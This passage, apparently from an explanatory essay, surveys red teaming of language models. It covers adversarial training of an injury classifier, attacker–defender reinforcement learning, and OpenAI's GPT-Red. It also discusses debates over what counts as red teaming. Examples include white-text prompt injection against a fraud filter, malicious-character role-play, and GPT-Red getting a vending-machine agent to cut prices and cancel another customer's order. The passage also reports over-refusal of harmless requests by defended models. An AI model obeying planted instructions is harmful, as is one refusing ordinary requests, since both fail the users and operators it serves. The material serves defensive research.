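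About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some filled in the same template repeatedly, which was a quick way to earn money at a fixed rate per set of conversations. Nobody in the data set tried to get the models to write harmful code, though the models' training text had included code. Ganguli and colleagues found a successful type of attack that no worker had tried, in which the user asks the assistant to play a malicious character. Defenders in spam filtering knew what counted as a failure, but Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the space of possible harms from language models is "unknown and unbounded".

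### How long the next failure takes to find

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research avoided much of this difficulty by choosing one narrow failure. Their system took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, in which no character was supposed to be injured. One model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those it classified as describing an injury. The system failed whenever the classifier accepted a sentence that described an injury, and ordinary readers could usually recognise such a sentence.

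They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed, which added 1,492 training examples.
2. A language model paraphrased these, and Ziegler and colleagues kept paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. After people had labelled them, this added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that used gradients to highlight the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples.

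To keep the comparison fair, they removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time. They then measured how long contractors needed to find a failure.

| Attack method | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time attackers needed. The estimates for attackers without the tool are less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the retrained classifier. Most new attacks on the final classifier also worked on earlier versions, so the weaknesses they exploited were mostly old ones that retraining had not fixed, rather than new ones it had created.

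Performance on ordinary stories hardly changed. Each version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, too few errors to show which version was better, even though people had labelled 100,000 examples for the test. All the classifiers had low miss rates because they used a very strict threshold, which rejected a sentence if its score for injury exceeded about 0.2%. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, presumably because a story can continue in many harmless ways. An assistant that has to answer a particular question has fewer alternatives.

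Doubling the search time is a modest gain if a single failure is catastrophic. At 26 minutes each, one contractor would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. Search time also depends on who attacks. As the classifier improved, the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, but the researchers used different strategies and found plainer injuries that the classifier still missed.

The experiment also shows how far practice was from Christiano's argument. The classifier had 304 million weights. If each is stored in 16 bits, the halving argument allows for nearly five billion errors before the search must end, while the three rounds supplied 18,910 examples. The argument also assumes that at least one of the models the developers can train makes no errors. Ziegler and colleagues thought many of the remaining failures came from the limited ability of such a small network, so there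 may have been no such model.

### Training attacker and defender together

Every round of the injury study required people to write or label examples. Ziegler and colleagues had tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker. Researchers have since got automated attackers to work and now train them alongside the defender, as Perez and colleagues had suggested. This training is a form of coevolution, but it adjusts each model's weights by reinforcement learning instead of selecting from a population.

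*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model as both attacker and defender. The resulting defender had 17.33% better safety results than one trained against a fixed attacker. The attacks also stayed more varied than when only the attacker learned.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used separate models for the two sides, which took turns learning. A third model, GPT-4.1, acted as judge. Write A for its score, from 0 to 1, of how fully an answer achieves the harmful aim, and H for its score of how helpful an answer to a harmless request is. Leaving out the extra rewards for well-formed attacks, the two sides have these goals:

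attacker: maximise the average of A

defender: maximise the average of (1 − A) on harmful requests + the average of H on harmless requests

Without H, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

To learn from the scores, each model makes several attempts at the same task and compares them:

advantage = (score of this attempt − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

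Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the successful attack has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes attacks like the successful one more likely. If all four attacks fail with the same score, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing, which is the disengagement problem from coevolution. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a defender easily dominates an untrained attacker, so they first trained the attacker alone.

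The next table shows how often attacks from three standard collections succeeded against the same small language model after different kinds of training. AdvGRPO is Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, and AdvGame is an earlier one by Paulus and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures in the first three rows from Paulus and colleagues' published results. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

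| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted the most attacks but also refused more harmless requests. AdvGRPO barely reduced the share of harmless requests answered on XSTest, but on another set that share fell from 99.2% to 88.8% with the larger attacker. But the larger attacker produced a more resistant defender, as one would expect if a defender learns only from attacks that sometimes succeed.

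All the attack figures in the table come from fixed collections of attacks, none of them designed for the newly trained defenders. Tests of image defences had shown how much an adaptive attack can change the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, as Perez and colleagues' attacker had, and two published remedies failed to solve the problem. Bullwinkel's team suspected that this narrowness was why the defender did poorly on DAN, whose attacks have a different style, and suggested training against a more varied pool of defenders.

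Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, did this at OpenAI in what they call the largest documented training run for language-model safety. Their attacker focuses on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that an AI assistant will read while working for somebody else. They fixed the threat model in advance. The attacker may change one such item or a few unimportant files, and may test a limited number of attacks on the defender before submitting one. Any attack that breaks these rules earns no reward.

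The task makes some of the judging easier, because a program can often check whether the assistant revealed a secret number or deleted a folder, whereas the general harmfulness of an answer is a matter of opinion. A language model with a scoring guide judges attacks that try to get forbidden advice. To close one loophole, the designers rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

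In early runs with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for the weaknesses of each. Successful attacks often failed when Wallace and colleagues reused them against other defenders. An attacker trained against a fixed model did well mainly against that model. In a smaller experiment where both sides learned, later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so there was little sign of the forgetting that affects coevolution.

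GPT-Red broke an older OpenAI model in more cases than human contestants had on scenarios from a public contest held in 2025. It also worked against a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the machine and practised on a simulated copy. It then got the real machine to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

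OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. To make the test harder than the training, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and held back the stronger half. The model's success rate as a defender ranged from a little over 50% to 89% on the held-back attacks and on kinds of task left out of training. It resisted every human-written attack from the contest, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest's scenarios succeeded.

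These are the company's own figures, and the last two make the model look more robust than it is. The contestants wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. The fresh attacks were adapted to the model, but they came from GPT-Red, the same attacker used to train it. Testing a model against the attacker it was trained on can give misleading results, as it did for image classifiers trained against a one-step attack, although GPT-Red varies its attacks far more than a single gradient step does. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is far from solved, and that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red has never tried.

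## What language-model red teaming kept and what it dropped

GPT-Red's designers stated what the attacker could do, used its attacks to train the defender, and attacked the new model again. Many exercises called red teaming do much less, and some give people less than an hour to make a chatbot misbehave. Five features of the older military and security practice help to tell such exercises apart:

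1. A stated adversary. The red team imitates a particular kind of opponent, with that opponent's goals, resources and methods.
2. Independence. The red team doesn't answer to the people whose work it attacks.
3. Rules of engagement. Both sides agree beforehand what the team may attack, which methods are off limits and how it will report its findings.
4. A blue team that must respond. Somebody has the job of repairing what the red team finds.
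5. A second attack. The red team tries again after the repair.

Older exercises often fell short of this standard too. Repairs after Eligible Receiver 97 were slow, and Millennium Challenge was tightly controlled.

### Standing teams in companies

Several large companies keep permanent red teams for AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had published accounts of their teams. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from tests of more than 100 generative AI products.

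*Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) describes Google's AI red team, which works closely with the company's older security red team. The AI team chooses an attacker to imitate, such as a foreign government's hackers, a criminal or a malicious employee. Google's threat analysts tell the team what real attackers are doing, and researchers at DeepMind supply new techniques. The team adapts these techniques to Google's products, because an attack that does little harm in a laboratory can be disastrous if the model has access to sensitive data.

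In one example, a webmail service asks a language model whether each message is an attempt at fraud. The attacker adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, telling the model to classify the message as legitimate. The recipient never sees the paragraph, and the attacker loses nothing if the trick fails. Spammers who padded their messages with words common in legitimate mail were in a similar position. In another example, which requires no special knowledge of AI, the attacker tricks an engineer into giving him access to the company's network, finds the model there and copies it.

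Fabian and Crisp reserve "red teaming" for simulations like these, in which an attacker pursues a goal from start to finish. They call the search for prompts that produce bad output "adversarial testing" and expect the engineers who build a product to do it. By these definitions, most of the language-model studies in the previous section were adversarial testing.

| Feature | Google's 2023 account |
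|---|---|
| Stated adversary | Covered in detail |
| Independence | Partly covered: a dedicated team, but inside the company that builds the products |
| Rules of engagement | Not described |
| Blue team that must respond | Partly covered: defenders practise their response and improve detection, but no duty to repair is described |
| Second attack | Partly covered: the team should try new techniques on earlier targets, but no attack is tied to a repair |

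Fabian and Crisp call the early results highly successful but don't report how many weaknesses the team found or how many Google repaired. Their account is therefore weak evidence of how well the programme works, though it is good evidence of how Google designed it. They also write that some attacks have no simple fix. Other companies may find it hard to act on what a red team reports. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming for generative AI, names resistance, inertia and mediocrity as the organisational dynamics that shape such work.

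### What published exercises report

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared the stages of work reported in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, which attack computer networks and software. The counts came from an earlier review by several of the same researchers. The AI papers didn't report agreeing on goals and rules with the system's owner before an attack, scanning the system for ways in, analysing its weaknesses or exploiting flaws in ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none reported an attack on an AI component, whereas every AI paper did.

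That last contrast partly reflects how papers are classified, since few reviewers would count a paper as AI red teaming if it didn't include an attack on an AI system. The missing stages are more informative, but they only show what researchers publish. A company may have agreed rules with its testers without mentioning them in a paper.

A year earlier, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had examined six exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Five tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth was a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON, a hacker conference. Broad aims, such as finding any harmful behaviour, were more common than testing for specific threats. Crowdworkers and contest visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while in two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release.

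All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led to a decision against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems, because companies gave few details about fixes to models in public use. These six cases can't show how often red teaming stops a release, because they all come from public reports, and a company has little reason to publish one about a model it decided not to release.

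Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the harm they studied. In 69, people could disagree about whether the output was harmful, as they do about hate speech. Another 19 dealt with harms that hardly anyone disputes, such as leaks of private data, 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. Some papers limited the attacker to writing prompts, while others let the attacker tamper with the training data. Feffer and colleagues accepted red teaming as a useful umbrella term, but thought presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

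Many of the people who first attacked chatbots in public didn't call it red teaming. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. When asked what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering" and only four said "red teaming". Others suggested "alchemy" or "spellcasting".

Inie and colleagues chose the term "red teaming" themselves when they analysed the interviews. They gave five reasons: the attackers were testing limits, meant no harm, worked by hand, built on one another's discoveries and were willing to try things without knowing why they worked. The requirement to work by hand reflects the study's focus on manual attacks, and it would exclude the automated attackers that Perez and colleagues had already built.

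These people formed a loose online community with no agreed adversary or rules of engagement. Developers used the attacks that the community published, but no blue team was obliged to respond. Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time, so the interviews are a better guide to how the practice began than to how companies work now.

### The dispute over the name

Sven Cattell, who organised the DEF CON contest called "Generative Red Team", now thinks the name was wrong. He points out that some teams have managed the security risks of machine learning for over a decade. He says much of what newcomers call red teaming is either brand protection, which makes it harder to get a chatbot to say bad things, or safety assessment, such as testing for bias. He argues that neither is red teaming, because there is no adversary.

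Thousands of people signed up for a contest to test eight language models. One of their tasks was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem. CSET reported that some experts saw such prompting as closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming. It also warned that defining red teaming as prompting alone leaves out attacks such as stealing the model, and ignores AI systems that don't work with language.

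Cattell's distinction works well for bias tests, where the people harmed are often ordinary users who aren't attacking anything. It works less well for attempts to get forbidden advice, because someone who tries to talk a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb is an adversary, even if he never touches the software around the model.

Sinha and colleagues agree that AI red teams often fail to imitate realistic adversaries, but they want to correct this by making AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming. They argue that real attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination, so testing only the model may miss the problem.

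Cyber red teams also have established rules of engagement, shared tools and procedures for disclosing flaws. Sinha and colleagues give an example of what can happen without good coordination. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

Sinha and colleagues expect cyber teams to learn from AI specialists as well. Changing a few lines of code can often repair ordinary software, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. They therefore recommend designing systems that stay secure even if the model fails, with several layers of protection around it.

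Sinha and colleagues report their opponents' view that AI differs so much from other software that procedures borrowed from security would hold the work back. They reply that cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. This makes their proposal plausible, but they didn't test whether a merged team finds more failures than separate ones. They acknowledge that cyber red teams have mainly dealt with harm to organisations, and they recommend consulting specialists such as psychologists and sociologists about harms to people and society.

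Researchers who study social harms also change who does the testing. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a language model at Google. Each tester received instructions on which safety rule to make the model break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by gender, race or both.

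Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the other half. Under the standard procedure, two members of the group then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two points or more, a third member read both explanations and gave another rating. Weidinger and colleagues report that matching judges to the group made the ratings more sensitive to harm. A security specialist may not recognise an insult that members of the group would notice at once.

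Specific instructions also influence which failures testers find. Weidinger and colleagues grouped conversations by theme, drawing on STAR, two earlier red-teaming exercises and real users' complaints. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 954 of 3,165 complaints (30%), but only 52 of 3,976 STAR conversations (1%) and even smaller shares of the two earlier exercises. STAR was meant to test particular safety rules, so the gap is not a flaw in itself, but a good result on those rules is weak evidence about the answers users complained about most often.

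*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) criticises current practice for favouring risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulation or have caused public controversy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes testing both the model and the whole system throughout development, with teams that have both technical and social expertise.

The name "red teaming" can arguably also apply without an adversary. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. A search for unknown stereotypes fits this description of red teaming. Its results can support a claim about how a model treats its users, but they are not evidence that the model can withstand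 someone trying to break into the system.

### Official definitions

The US executive order on AI of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". As Feffer and colleagues quote the definition, this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and dedicated teams usually carry it out with adversarial methods. The flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

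The order's definition of red teaming covers the bias tests that Cattell excludes. It mentions adversarial methods but does not require a particular adversary, independence from the developers, repairs, or a second attack. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. It gives red teaming as an example of such testing but doesn't define the term. Industry bodies have written their own definitions. According to Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*, the software-security organisation OWASP calls red teaming a "structured approach to identify vulnerabilities and mitigate risks across AI systems". This definition includes mitigation, which is part of the blue team's work. It is guidance for companies and has no legal force.

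### Questions to ask about a published result

Feffer and colleagues suspect that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to enforce it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for public red teaming by third parties. This would help with independence but would not settle who must act on the findings.

What a red team finds also depends on its access to the model and the time it has. Some experts get a version of the model without its safeguards, while most testers can only send prompts to the finished product. In the crowdsourced exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, people with little time concentrated on failures that were easy to produce. A short exercise may find nothing in a difficult area because nobody tried for long enough.

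The report should also say what counted as success, who judged it and what instructions the attackers received. At a later public contest, CSET found that judges rated every submission by hand, because people often disagree about what counts as a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) applies the standards of scientific measurement to attack success rates. Two models' rates are hard to compare if one test counted any rude reply and the other only usable instructions for a crime.

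Even the wording of the instructions can change the rate. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An automated attacker produced 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran these against five models, for a total of 22,500 runs.

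Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Success was also higher when the instructions included examples, and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. The last two findings are less certain, because the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which differed in other ways too. Human testers may also respond to instructions differently from a program. The experiment is still a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results.

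Finally, readers can check what the developers changed and whether anyone tested the changed model with new attacks adapted to the repair. A report that gives only the number of failures found describes the model before the repair, which may not be the one people are using.
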